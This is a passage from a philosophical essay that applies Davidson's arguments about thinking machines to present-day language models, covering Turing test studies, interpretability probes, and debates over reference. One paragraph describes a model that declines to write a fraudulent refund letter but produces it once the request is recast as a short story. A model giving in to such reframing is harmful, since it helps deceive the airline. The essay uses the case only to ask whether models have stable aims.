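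Davidson concludes that the interrogator has "no clue" to the object's semantics, because he can't see how its words are connected with anything else. This is a little too strong, since both of them can respond to the words on the screen. If the interrogator types "Tusday" and the object points out the missing letter, its reply depends on something in front of them both. He can also ask whether it is raining where he is. Davidson could answer that spelling is a tiny part of what people talk about, and that somebody may be supplying the machine with weather reports. But then typed conversation provides too little evidence about the object's semantics, rather than none.

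The next change gives the interrogator much more evidence. Davidson brings the object into view, among things that it and the interrogator can both observe. The interrogator can see whether it says that the milk is boiling over when that is happening, and whether it stops saying so when he takes the pan off the heat. If the object has a body that can respond to much of what he notices, he learns which of its words go with which things.

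He still doesn't know how the object came to respond this way. With a person, we can safely assume that the responses came from past dealings with the things in question, but a computer's builders may have installed them. The story of the cogs was meant to show why the origin of the responses matters.

In the final version, the interrogator keeps watching the object. If it calls a hedgehog a brush, is pricked and corrected, and never makes that mistake again, the interrogator has seen it acquire part of the history that Davidson requires. Davidson also allows that somebody might tell us the history. A reliable record of how engineers had trained a machine would then be evidence about its mind, and could shorten the time the interrogator needs to watch. Davidson doesn't say how long that is, and no length of time would remove every doubt. This needn't be a problem for his view, because he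 says that our ways of telling that people think are fallible too.

Davidson says Turing's test fails because "it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". This is almost the reverse of the complaint critics often make, that Turing looked only at a machine's outward performance. Davidson still thinks Turing was right on an important point, that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the object.

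### Language models in Turing's game

Machines have now passed the version of the test that Davidson criticised. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) defines a pass as interrogators choosing the machine as the human at least half the time. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen, knowing that one was human, and had to say which after five minutes. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 126 students took part in one study and 158 people recruited online in another.

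Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two sets of instructions. One told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other also gave it a persona, an introverted young person who knew a lot about internet culture and used its slang. In a later study with 205 new participants, the conversations lasted fifteen minutes. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Dolan gives these results:

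| Machine | Instructions | Minutes | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | – | 15 | 17% |

Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did better than Turing predicted, since interrogators identified them correctly only 64 and 62 per cent of the time. With a persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed against. Davidson had noticed that Turing never said how he would interpret such a result. Turing would apparently have to count it as a win for the computer, but Davidson says we might also call it a failure to simulate a human being.

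The persona, a few lines about a shy young person, doubled GPT-4.5's score. It is hard to believe that those lines gave the model the ability to think, so the score must depend heavily on something else. Interrogators tended to judge whoever made small typing errors, didn't know things, and answered informally to be human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". This supports Davidson's decision to stop comparing the machine with a person.

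The students were slightly better than the online participants at picking out the human, possibly because they could ask each other about the campus. This is relevant to Davidson's view because, if the explanation is right, having shared surroundings to check answers against helped a little even when people could only type to each other.

On Davidson's view, passing the Turing test shows that somebody's knowledge of English and of the world lies behind the replies, but not that the machine itself has any of this knowledge. Extending the conversation from five minutes to fifteen gives the interrogator more typed replies but still doesn't let them see the machine interact with anything. Failing the test wouldn't show that the machine can't think, since an object can think without resembling a person.

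### What a program leaves out

The engineers might offer to show us the program. Davidson supposes that a thinking computer exists and that we know its program in every detail, and asks why we still couldn't tell from the program what the computer is thinking.

A program specifies which marks a device accepts, what it does with them and which marks it produces. Suppose a short program makes a device add one to a stored number whenever a switch closes, and display the result. The device counts visitors at a museum door and tins beside a cannery conveyor belt. The program is the same in both places and has no reference to visitors or tins. If we knew only the program, we could explain why the display changed from 211 to 212, but we couldn't tell what the device was counting, or even that it was counting anything.

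Davidson says that a program, however complicated, lets us explain why a device produces certain marks when it receives others, as long as we describe both by their form. We can't tell from the program what the marks refer to or whether they are true. The programmer may have meant them to represent something, but they don't automatically represent the same thing for the device.

This seems right, but it establishes less than it may appear to. We can find out what the counter counts just by seeing where somebody installed it. An engineer who knows both the program and what is connected to the switch is no longer limited to syntax. Davidson needs another argument to show that she couldn't work out a computer's thoughts from everything she knows.

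### Tarski, and the sheep and the goats

Davidson says that Tarski "clinched the matter" of the difference between syntax and semantics. Tarski's theorem applies to any consistent language that can express a certain amount of arithmetic and so, by giving each of its sentences a number, can describe its own sentences. Such a language can define its own syntax. It can say, for example, which strings of symbols are sentences. Suppose it could also define a predicate "True" that applied to all its true sentences and to no others. Then for every sentence S of the language:

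- True("S") if and only if S.

But in a language of this kind we can always construct a sentence L for which the following holds:

- L if and only if not True("L").

If we put L in place of S in the first line, we get "True("L") if and only if L". Together with the second line, this implies that L is true if and only if it isn't true, which is a contradiction. So the language can't define its own truth predicate.

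Tarski's theorem shows that such a language can't define truth for its own sentences, so truth isn't one of the formal features of sentences that it can describe. Davidson is right to see a difference here between syntax and semantics. But Tarski also showed how to define truth for many languages by using a richer one, and the engineer who reads the program can write her account of the computer in English rather than in the language of the program, using words like "refers" and "true".

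The gap between marks and what they are about also exists where Tarski's theorem doesn't apply. In 1929 the logician Mojżesz Presburger showed that, for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a mechanical procedure can sort all the true sentences from the false ones. This is an exception to Davidson's claim that syntax can't classify sentences as true or false. Even so, a stranger who followed the procedure wouldn't learn from it that the symbols stood for numbers, because the same marks and rules can be about different things. The museum counter shows this without any theorem. Tarski's result fits Davidson's picture, but Davidson's conclusion about programs doesn't need it and gains little from it.

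Davidson illustrates the gap with a story about a man who counts sheep to get to sleep. Now and then a goat slips into the line. The man is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat", but he can still identify each animal by its number. After twelve animals he can truly say that one group consists of numbers 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, and the other of numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11. He can't use these lists to classify the thirteenth animal or to say anything general, such as that goats have horns.

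Likewise, Davidson thinks that every mental event is also a physical event, so a physicist could in principle identify each one. But physics may still have no way of sorting them into beliefs that it will rain and hopes that it won't. The story shows how this could be so, but doesn't prove it. If the man woke up a little, he might notice that some of the animals had beards and others had wool, and begin to sort them without the words he had forgotten. Davidson knows that the story isn't proof, since he introduces the conclusion with "so it may be" and then says he has to give a reason for believing it.

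### Causes and norms

Our everyday descriptions of the mind contain causal claims. If a woman sees that there is a bird in the bush, a bird must be causing her to believe it. If Cain killed Abel intentionally, a desire for Abel's death must have caused what he did. We also say what someone believes by mentioning the things the belief is about. Davidson says that Columbus could have been wrong that the world was round, but he couldn't have believed it if there had been no world.

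Somebody might object that people are just devices for processing information, and that a serious science of the mind should describe their inner states without mentioning anything outside them. Davidson agrees that a precise science would avoid descriptions that partly concern the outside world, but he denies that their replacements would tell us about thought and action.

In the physical sciences, replacing causal concepts is usually a sign of progress. We can explain why salt disappeared in a glass of water by saying that salt is soluble, but a chemist who knows what makes salt dissolve can give a better explanation without using the word "soluble". So the causal character of mental concepts can't by itself protect them from replacement. Davidson raises this difficulty himself, and asks why knowledge of the brain or of a program shouldn't replace the concepts of belief and desire in the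 same way.

Davidson's answer is that mental concepts are also normative. To find out what people think, we have to find them largely rational by our own standards, as the principle of charity says. Every science uses norms to choose between theories. An astronomer may prefer one theory of black holes because it is simpler, but she doesn't have to assume that black holes are rational. Someone who studies thought also has to find norms in the thing she studies.

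Suppose an engineer notices that one unit inside a robot is active whenever the robot says that its train is late. She labels the unit "believes the train is late". One morning the unit is active, but the robot runs to the station, tells another passenger that the train is on time, and seems surprised when it doesn't come. We would conclude that the label was wrong, at least that morning. The engineer chose the label because it made sense of what the robot said and did, so she has to give it up if it no longer does.

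Davidson's argument depends mostly on this step, because it still applies to someone who knows the robot's surroundings as well as its program. But the step may not justify his conclusion that there *must* be some slack between mental and physical descriptions, which better science won't remove. We also use norms to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, yet a program that doesn't use norms may sort nearly all English sentences correctly. Similarly, a physical condition might always match our judgements about belief.

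Davidson would say that if the match were a strict law, we could have to credit people who met the physical condition with beliefs that made no sense alongside everything else they thought. That is a good reason not to define belief by such a condition, but a weaker reason to deny that a reliable correlation exists. Smart's remark about relative plausibility concerned this argument.

### The same premise in the Chinese room

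Searle and Davidson both start from the premise that a program is purely syntactic and that syntax doesn't determine meaning. They draw different conclusions from it:

- Searle: nothing understands merely because it runs a program.
- Davidson: nobody can tell what a device understands merely by knowing its program.

Searle's conclusion is about what produces understanding, while Davidson's is about what reveals it. Davidson says that a program's lack of semantics doesn't prove that a device running it has none. The museum counter counts visitors even though its program doesn't mention them. This shows that a device can have connections with the world that its program doesn't mention, though not that the counter understands anything.

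Davidson could accept Searle's conclusion, since he also thinks that a computer needs more than a program in order to think, though the two disagree about what else it needs.

Searle and Davidson both think that written answers passed through a door don't show whether anything in the Chinese room understands Chinese, but they would investigate the room differently. Searle relies on the man with the rule book, who can report that the symbols mean nothing to him. Davidson would give the whole room cameras and limbs and see whether its answers depended on what was going on around it. The man's report wouldn't settle the matter for Davidson, because the man may be only one part of the thinker.

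### The case for looking inside

A robot that only looked up its reactions in a list could pass Davidson's final version of the test, which is awkward for his method. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recall a similar machine, now known as Blockhead, which Block described in 1981 as an objection to Turing. Blockhead has a database of every possible conversation and replies to whatever we type by looking up a stored response. The robot would have a stored reaction to every possible series of things it might see and hear. What it did on a given day would depend on everything that had happened to it, so it would appear to learn. An interpreter could watch it for years and find it perfectly reasonable, but most of us would begin to doubt that it could think if we opened it and found only the list.

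A list that gave the robot a sensible reaction to each series of events would be impossibly long, but Davidson can't object to that, because he sets technical obstacles aside. His best reply is that someone had to decide on those reactions, so the good sense belongs to whoever wrote the list. He makes a similar point about the programmer who supplies the meaning of a computer's words. To give this reply, though, he needs to know how the robot got its list, and he couldn't learn that by watching the robot. He can count this as part of the robot's history, but then an investigator might have to open the robot to learn its history.

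In 1974 the American philosopher David Lewis replied to Davidson's account of radical interpretation with a problem in which the interpreter can look inside the person from the start. We know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing yet about his mind, and we have to work out from the physical facts what he believes, desires and means. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts this with Davidson's version, which he says restricts the interpreter to behaviour. Davidson's interpreter doesn't examine brains, but does see the speaker's surroundings and may know something of the speaker's past, so Chalmers's description is not quite fair.

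Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his task in real life, because nobody knows that much about Karl. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for artificial systems. We can record the complete state of a computer at every moment, and see what it would do if we changed something. He proposes that researchers build a "thought logging" system that would use this information to list the computer's propositional attitudes over time. In his example, a chess computer has the goal of winning, judges with 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and then makes it.

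Besides the program, Chalmers's interpreter uses the relevant facts about the environment and needs a theory of which physical or computational conditions amount to having a given attitude. He says that no complete theory of this kind exists yet. Most candidates rely on the idea that an inner state represents whatever it reliably carries information about, the idea that it represents whatever it leads the system to deal with, or both.

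One of the experiments he discusses uses both. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network to play the board game Othello, then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify what was on each square from the network's internal activity. A probe could detect, for instance, whether there was a black piece on e4. Researchers can also alter the activity so that the probe classifies that piece as white. The network then makes moves that would suit a board with a white piece on e4.

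In another experiment, researchers located the part of a language model that seemed most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They altered it so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The altered model would also advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the change didn't work in reverse. When the input said that Rome has a tower and stopped before its name, the model didn't supply the Eiffel Tower.

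Davidson could point out that both experiments depend on interpretation. The researchers could train the Othello probe only because they already knew what was on the board. They judged that they had changed what the network represented, rather than merely damaged it, because its new moves made sense for the new position. Anyone who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome should also think of it when asked about towers in Rome. Davidson says an interpreter has to use norms of this kind, and this one is the reason for hesitating to say that the altered language model had that belief.

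Chalmers himself accepts one such norm, that a system with a desire will do what it believes will satisfy that desire. He thinks this is probably part of what beliefs and desires are. So his view is closer to Davidson's than the contrast between inside and outside suggests. They disagree mainly about whether norms like this allow a general theory that would take us from computational facts to thoughts.

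Internal evidence also has a gap that Davidson would recognise. Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. A probe can show that the information is present, and if removing that information makes the model choose the wrong verb forms, the model uses it. They add that neither result shows that the state can be correct or incorrect, as a genuine representation must be. Showing this requires a theory of what the state is supposed to do, which usually appeals to how evolution or training selected it.

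With such a theory, the researchers could look at cases where the model produced a plural verb for a singular subject. If the probe's output was "plural", and changing the state to "singular" corrected the verb, they would have some evidence that the model had misrepresented the sentence. This still wouldn't satisfy Davidson, because it would show only that a state inside the model could be wrong, and he requires a thinker to understand that it could be wrong.

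### What Davidson could accept

Davidson could accept much of this research. He says it would be foolish to deny that, as we learn more about the brain, we will explain more precisely why people think and act as they do. We already know much about how chemicals affect people's attention and mood. He could say the same about research on the insides of computers.

Davidson could also let internal evidence correct an interpretation. Doctors learned to read X-rays partly by comparing the shadows with what surgeons found, and can now detect a fracture that nobody can see from outside. Similarly, engineers who had established which beliefs went with a robot's inner states might catch it lying about the train. One lie wouldn't threaten the interpretation, because lying makes sense if the robot has something to gain from it. But if the log kept indicating that the robot believed one thing, while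 everything the robot said and did, in every situation, made sense only if it believed another, Davidson would say that the log was wrong.

Davidson has more reason to resist one of Chalmers's responses to externalism. If what a thought is about depends on the environment, no one could tell from a log based only on a system's internal states whether it is thinking about water or about the similar liquid on Twin Earth. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment, which Davidson would welcome, or logging only "narrow" content, the part that doesn't depend on anything outside the system. In practice we might replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Davidson could reply that the system also needs some connection with clear things and liquids before it can think of anything as a clear liquid.

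Chalmers also proposes a less demanding kind of log. People disagree about whether computers have minds, so he suggests using a broader notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat may have goals and represent the temperature. Davidson could accept such a log without changing his view, since he already allows that a system with no desires can represent ends and strategies. For the same reason, we couldn't use the log to find out whether the engineers had made the additions. It might list winning at chess as a goal whether or not the computer had any idea what winning was.

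## The method applied to language models

Davidson asked what we must add to the computers of 1990 before they can think. We can ask the same question about the language models of late 2026, and reuse the example of the traveller who consulted the airline computer, with a language model in the computer's place.

She can choose between two systems. One is a text-only model. It was trained only on text, and she can communicate with it only by typing. The other, which I'll call the assistant, also accepts photographs, searches the web, runs programs and fills in booking forms, and it can spend hours on a single task. Many of the systems companies now sell resemble the assistant, so an argument about text-only models may not apply to them.

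Both systems produce text in the same way, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. At first the vector for "cat" is the same in every sentence. The model then passes the vectors through many layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the tokens before it, so the later vector for "cat" also carries information about its context. From the last token's final vector, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", it may give "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

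To train the model, engineers give it the beginning of an existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust the model slightly to improve its predictions. Later they fine-tune it: people or other models rate its responses, and the engineers adjust it to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. The assistant also includes software that carries out some of what the model writes. If the model writes a request to search an airline's website, the software runs the search and adds the result to the text.

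### Repertoire and competing desires

Both systems can now supply the facts that Davidson found missing in 1990. Either can tell the traveller what a flight is, where Turin is and which day follows Tuesday. If she says the flight leaves only on Tuesdays and she will reach Turin on a Wednesday, it can work out that she will have to wait six days. It can also discuss what winning means in chess, tennis and an election.

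Davidson would still ask whether the system has this information or merely contains it. One reason for doubt is that the software picks each token partly at random, and engineers set the degree of randomness with a number called the temperature. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that whenever the temperature is above zero, a model may contradict itself when asked the same question again, even though nothing in the context explains the difference. If a clerk at Turin airport told one passenger that the flight was on Tuesday and the next that it was on Thursday, for no reason, we would soon doubt that he had any belief about the flight.

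In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) warn against the performance–existence fallacy, which is inferring from a system's poor performance that it has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and adults remember events that never happened, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Davidson can agree, because the principle of charity leaves room for plenty of mistakes, though if a system contradicted itself enough about Tuesdays, it would have nothing we could call a belief about them. On ordinary subjects like weekdays and airports, present systems contradict themselves rarely enough for us to make sense of what they produce. As far as information goes, engineers have largely made this addition to both systems.

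The evidence about desires is more mixed. Engineers fine-tune models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and these aims can conflict. If the traveller asks the assistant to get her a refund by inventing a death in her family, it may decline and offer to look up the airline's refund rules instead. The assistant then seems to put honesty ahead of helpfulness, whereas Davidson's chess computer had no other aim to weigh against winning.

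But she might then ask for the same letter as part of a short story, and get it. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that they promote goals. People are inconsistent too, and a man who hates lying might be tricked this way once. But if the model's apparent preference changed with every rewording, we would have no reason to say it had one. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. For now, we can say that the assistant trades one aim off against another, but not that it wants anything.

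### Whether text about dogs is a trace of dogs

History is the hardest of Davidson's requirements for a text-only model to meet, because the model has had no direct contact with things such as dogs. Davidson denies that a computer without such contact can mean dog by the word "dog". But he requires only that a thought trace back "somehow" to samples, and the sentences about dogs in the training text trace back to people who had dealt with dogs.

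The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can refer to things through the history of how those words have been used. They rely on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names, in which somebody first names a thing and later speakers pick up the name from one another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who reject the conclusion, repeat the main example. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she knows nothing else about him. Gödel actually proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so she must be referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can refer to things in the same way, because its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

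Kripke added that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If I hear about Napoleon and give his name to my pet aardvark, I am not referring to the emperor when I use the name for the animal. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have this sort of intention. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words refer anyway. In his view, the intention matters only because it ensures that a speaker continues an existing practice. People need it because they could start a new practice instead. Koch argues that a model doesn't need it, because engineers designed the model to keep using words as its training text does. He extends the argument to words for kinds of thing.

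Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words the way people do. Somebody who calls a beach ball red can usually see it. In his reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch points out that Kripke's account is meant to cover speakers who couldn't recognise the things they name.

Green thinks there is an easier route to the same conclusion. A man who knows no Swahili can utter the sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with attention to its grammar, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs. The word would not refer to dogs if dust happened to settle in the shape of those letters. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words refer as the man's do. Koch answers that the man must also intend to produce a sentence of Swahili, because someone who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" hasn't said the word.

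Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it shows only that the word "dog" in a model's output refers to dogs. Davidson's requirement is about thoughts, and a word can refer to something even if whatever produced it had no thought about that thing. The man who recites the Swahili sentence, for example, refers to dogs without knowing it.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that a model's outputs can be true or false but thinks Koch has misdescribed the training. Wheeler says that training uses sentences only as data about which words follow which, just as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. He traces the meaning of the outputs to the designers instead. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank sends a message for "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, though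 nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler thinks it is enough that the people who set up the system intended its messages to refer to customers. Similarly, he argues, ChatGPT's designers intended it to answer questions with true sentences, and they largely succeeded. He adds that if a duplicate of the model had come into existence by accident, like Swampman, its outputs would not be true.

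Part of Wheeler's evidence about the training is ChatGPT's own account of it, which he treats as a summary of published documents. His comparison with counting also underrates what training achieves. We learn nothing about philosophy by counting occurrences of "and", but Wheeler himself says that the trained model has implicitly internalised a conception of the world. If so, it has learned more from sentences about dogs than how often the word "dog" occurs.

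Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the outputs of language models have no meaning. If a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment, even if she is mistaken and everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Infinitely many possible languages could use the same marks, so a speaker's intentions and beliefs have to connect her words with one of those languages. They argue that models have no such intentions or beliefs, so if a model produces the sentence "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", the sentence has only the meaning we choose to give it, like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like English.

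Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about models partly by saying that "bat" has the same vector in both senses. This is true of the first vector, but on Goldstein and Levinstein's description the later ones vary with the context, so words like "cave" or "cricket" earlier in the text would change them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict a token, because engineers trained it to do that. But evolution favoured people who had children, and it doesn't follow that whenever we intend anything, we intend to have children.

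In another argument, they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would produce the same outputs. They conclude that meaning has no effect on what a model produces. An externalist can accept this and still think the words refer. Suppose every book the girl read about squid had used the word "squid" in the same sentences, but for a different sea creature. She would talk as she does now, but about that other creature. The statistics also seem unlikely to stay the same if the meanings were so different, since people write about dogs barking at postmen partly because dogs do bark at postmen.

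Davidson requires causal ties to things as well as relations between thoughts, so he couldn't do without a causal trace by saying that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning alone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against that view. It implies that "and" means what it does because we can infer each half of a sentence from the whole, and the whole from both halves. They answer that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, with a light that comes on only when both switches are down, without meaning "and".

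Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a model's vectors, as well as its words, could be about anything, and call this the vector grounding problem. They argue that an internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through selection. Fine-tuning might provide such a function when raters reward answers for being true and not just for sounding likely. On this account, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to refer to things, and having one wouldn't be enough. Their proposal comes closer than Koch's to what Davidson needs because it concerns what goes on inside the model as well as its output.

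### What Davidson's text permits

Davidson's text rules out the conclusion that a language model's outputs are meaningless. He says the interrogator in Turing's game is "quite right" to take the object's productions to have meaning, even if the object means nothing by them. He would agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that a speaker needs intentions in order to mean something, but he allows words to have a meaning that someone else gave them.

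Davidson suggests that a programmer may have connected the words with things, which is close to Wheeler's appeal to designers. This explanation has to be extended somewhat to cover language models, because nobody at an AI company deliberately connected "dog" with dogs. Koch's account would explain the connections at least as well, since they come from the people who wrote the training text. Davidson insists only that there must be some connection, because otherwise the object's English would not be intelligible.

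None of this gives the text-only model a thought about dogs. Davidson allows that we can get the subject of a thought from other people, but only if we also have experience of our own. The girl can think about squid she has read about because she has seen fish, water and arms. Any one thought may be connected to its object indirectly, but he says that nobody understands a language without many connections between her words and her experiences. A text-only model fails this requirement because everything it has about the world outside text comes from other people.

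A language model has dealt with a great many words, so Davidson's remarks about samples might allow it a thought about the word "dog" before it could have one about a dog. It would then be like a scholar who had memorised every inscription in a lost language and could complete any broken line, but had no idea what the inscriptions were about. But it is doubtful that anything could have the concept of a word without knowing that people use words to talk about other things.

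The assistant is in a better position. A photograph of a dog exists because light from a dog reached a camera, so a system trained on photographs has a trace of dogs that doesn't depend entirely on what anyone wrote. We would hardly deny that a girl who had seen squid only in photographs could think about squid. The assistant's connection to aeroplane seats is closer still. When it books seat 14C, the airline stops selling that seat, and if the booking fails, the assistant receives a message and can try another. These are causal interactions with the world in a fairly ordinary sense.

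So the assistant has some of the history that Davidson requires, more for some subjects than for others. It may have dealt with thousands of bookings but never with an aeroplane. If engineers put a similar system in a robot, and it spent several years in a house with a dog and learned from what happened there, it would be hard to say what part of the history was still missing.

### Learning and the correction of errors

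Davidson also requires a thinker to be able to learn. Training is plainly some kind of learning, but engineers usually stop adjusting a model before the public uses it. If the traveller says that she can't sit by a window, the assistant can use this information for the rest of the conversation, because her remark is part of the text that it continues. The information will be gone by the next conversation unless the software has saved it.

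We can use detachment to see how much this matters. Suppose a man with a brain injury can't form lasting new memories. He can follow a conversation for some minutes and depends on a notebook for the rest. He is still a thinking creature, so the ability to form lasting new memories is detachable. It would be much harder to detach the earlier life in which he learned to talk and met the things he talks about. The assistant's poor memory therefore counts against it less than any gap in its past. Both systems probably learn well enough during a conversation to satisfy Davidson.

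The assistant can also correct some of its mistakes. It may write a short program to compare fares, run it, get an error message and change the faulty line. The text-only model depends on what people type. If the traveller objects that the date it gave her isn't a Tuesday, it may apologise and give another. This is weak evidence that it recognises a mistake, because apologies are common in training text and it might apologise just as readily if she had the date wrong. She can test this by objecting to a correct answer. If it accepted her good objections and resisted her bad ones, we would have some reason to think that it distinguished what she said from what was true.

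Davidson requires an understanding of error, not just a change of behaviour after a disappointment. The assistant may report that it treated fares in euros as pounds, and then correct every total the mistake affected. If the report merely resembled what people write when they find a mistake, it wouldn't reliably lead to the right corrections. If Ludwig is right that a solitary creature could get the idea of error from empty bushes and wrong turnings, the assistant might get it from failed programs. The assistant therefore has a reasonable claim to this addition, but we should be less confident about it than about the repertoire. The text-only model's claim is weaker, because it can check its answers only against other people's remarks.

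### Triangulating with a machine

The words on the traveller's screen are almost the only thing that both she and the text-only model can respond to. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests that training on what people have posted makes up for this by giving a model "a virtual shared world". This seems too generous. Davidson's two watchers can correct each other because the lion is there whatever either of them does. If the model's training text describes an airport as open and the airport has since closed, the model has no access to the airport itself to correct the error.

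At the airport, the traveller can point her phone at the departures board. If she asks the assistant about the flight at the top and it describes the one below, she can tell it to look again. She can see that its answers now depend on the board and on how she reacts to them. When a flight disappears from the board, both she and the assistant have to take account of the change. This exchange has the structure of Davidson's triangle, though it involves only a small part of the world.

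Triangulation between people and machines may be a matter of degree, which would fit Davidson's view that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree. It seems better to measure this by how much of what each says the other could check, now or later, against something they can both observe, than by how much of their surroundings they share. Two old friends on a bad telephone line share fewer surroundings than the traveller and her assistant do, yet they understand each other better, because each has spent a lifetime among the same sorts of things. Measured by what can be checked, the text-only model scores very low and the assistant somewhat higher, while a robot in the kitchen might score quite well.

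Davidson's method needs two creatures that find the same things similar. The assistant may have no sense of similarity of its own, and may group things as we do only because people labelled the pictures in its training data. Children also learn from adults where to draw many lines, such as the one between dogs and wolves, so a better test is how the assistant sorts things that nobody has labelled. If it sorts new animals much as the traveller would, then they share the tendency that Davidson asks for, whatever its source.

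A scale of this kind measures how much a pair can talk about, not at what point one of them acquires the idea of error. Two people who share only a kitchen can still understand that they might be wrong about whether the milk has gone off. On the evidence so far, the traveller can triangulate with the assistant about a few things they both deal with, but hardly at all with the text-only model.

### Belief, desire and interpreting too much

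Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether models have beliefs and desires into two parts, one about internal representations and the other about dispositions to act. They begin with the idea that a representation must carry information. On a strict definition by the philosopher Fred Dretske, an internal state *s* carries the information that *p* when, given suitable background conditions:

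- P(*p* | *s*) = 1

A weaker definition requires only that the state make *p* more likely:

- P(*p* | *s*) > P(*p*)

In the Othello experiment, the probes misread the squares only 1.7 per cent of the time, although the researchers had trained the model on lists of moves alone. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet four further conditions that philosophers have proposed. Their internal states affect what they produce, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, and have a structure like that of the things they represent. For example, the representations of colours resemble one another in the same ways as the colours do. Training also selects these states, somewhat as evolution might.

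Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. Davidson could agree without conceding that the models have any beliefs, since he distinguishes representing information from having it. They accept that beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act, and they leave open whether models have these dispositions.

One of the theories they consider is interpretationism, which says roughly that a thing has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. Davidson is one of its main sources. Critics object that it ascribes beliefs and desires too widely, because we can make sense of thermostats and missiles in this way. The objection takes a new form with language models. The traveller could ask the model for a letter in the voice of a pilot who loves Turin, and then for one in the voice of a passenger who hates it. She could interpret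 both letters easily. If that were enough for belief, the model would have acquired two conflicting sets of opinions within a minute.

We don't credit a novelist with the opinions of all her characters, because we can also see how she lives. With a text-only model, we have little to look at except more writing. The assistant also books flights, so we can compare its bookings with what it writes. If it chose the same kinds of flight whichever character it was writing as, we would have some reason to ascribe a preference to the assistant itself.

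Davidson's version of interpretation is much less exposed to this objection than the simple version, because his interpreter must also consider the object's surroundings and its past. But his critics dispute these further requirements. Somebody who thinks that Swampman has beliefs as soon as he is created can't appeal to history to deny that the text-only model has them.

### Arguing from what a system lacks

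Cappelen and Dever object to a whole style of argument about language models, which they call the Game of Lacks. The sceptic names something that thought requires and says that models lack it. Their list of examples includes the concept of truth, a body in our world, pleasure, and a connection between words and things. The argument has this form, where G is the missing feature:

1. If the model thinks, it has G.
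2. The model doesn't have G.
3. So the model doesn't think.

Cappelen and Dever sometimes deny the first premise. At other times they accept it and argue that, if we are more confident that the model thinks than that it lacks G, we can conclude that it has G. They support the claim that it thinks with ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then argue that answering questions implies knowledge, that knowledge implies belief, and so on, until the model has a complete set of mental states.

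Davidson's additions have exactly the form of the first premise, but he argues for each requirement separately rather than simply listing what computers lack. He also avoids what Cappelen and Dever call the "just an X" fallacy, which is to infer from the fact that a model predicts text that it only predicts text. He draws no such conclusion about a device from its program alone.

Cappelen and Dever's criticism has more force against some of the additions than others. If somebody insisted that the assistant had no supporting repertoire, even though it answered question after question about flights, weekdays and Italy, we could reasonably reply that the answers are better evidence than the theory behind the denial. The same reply doesn't work for history, because we know from how engineers trained the text-only model that it has never met a dog, and good conversation about dogs couldn't show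 otherwise. Cappelen and Dever would have to reject the requirement of a history itself, which brings us back to the arguments about Swampman and learning.

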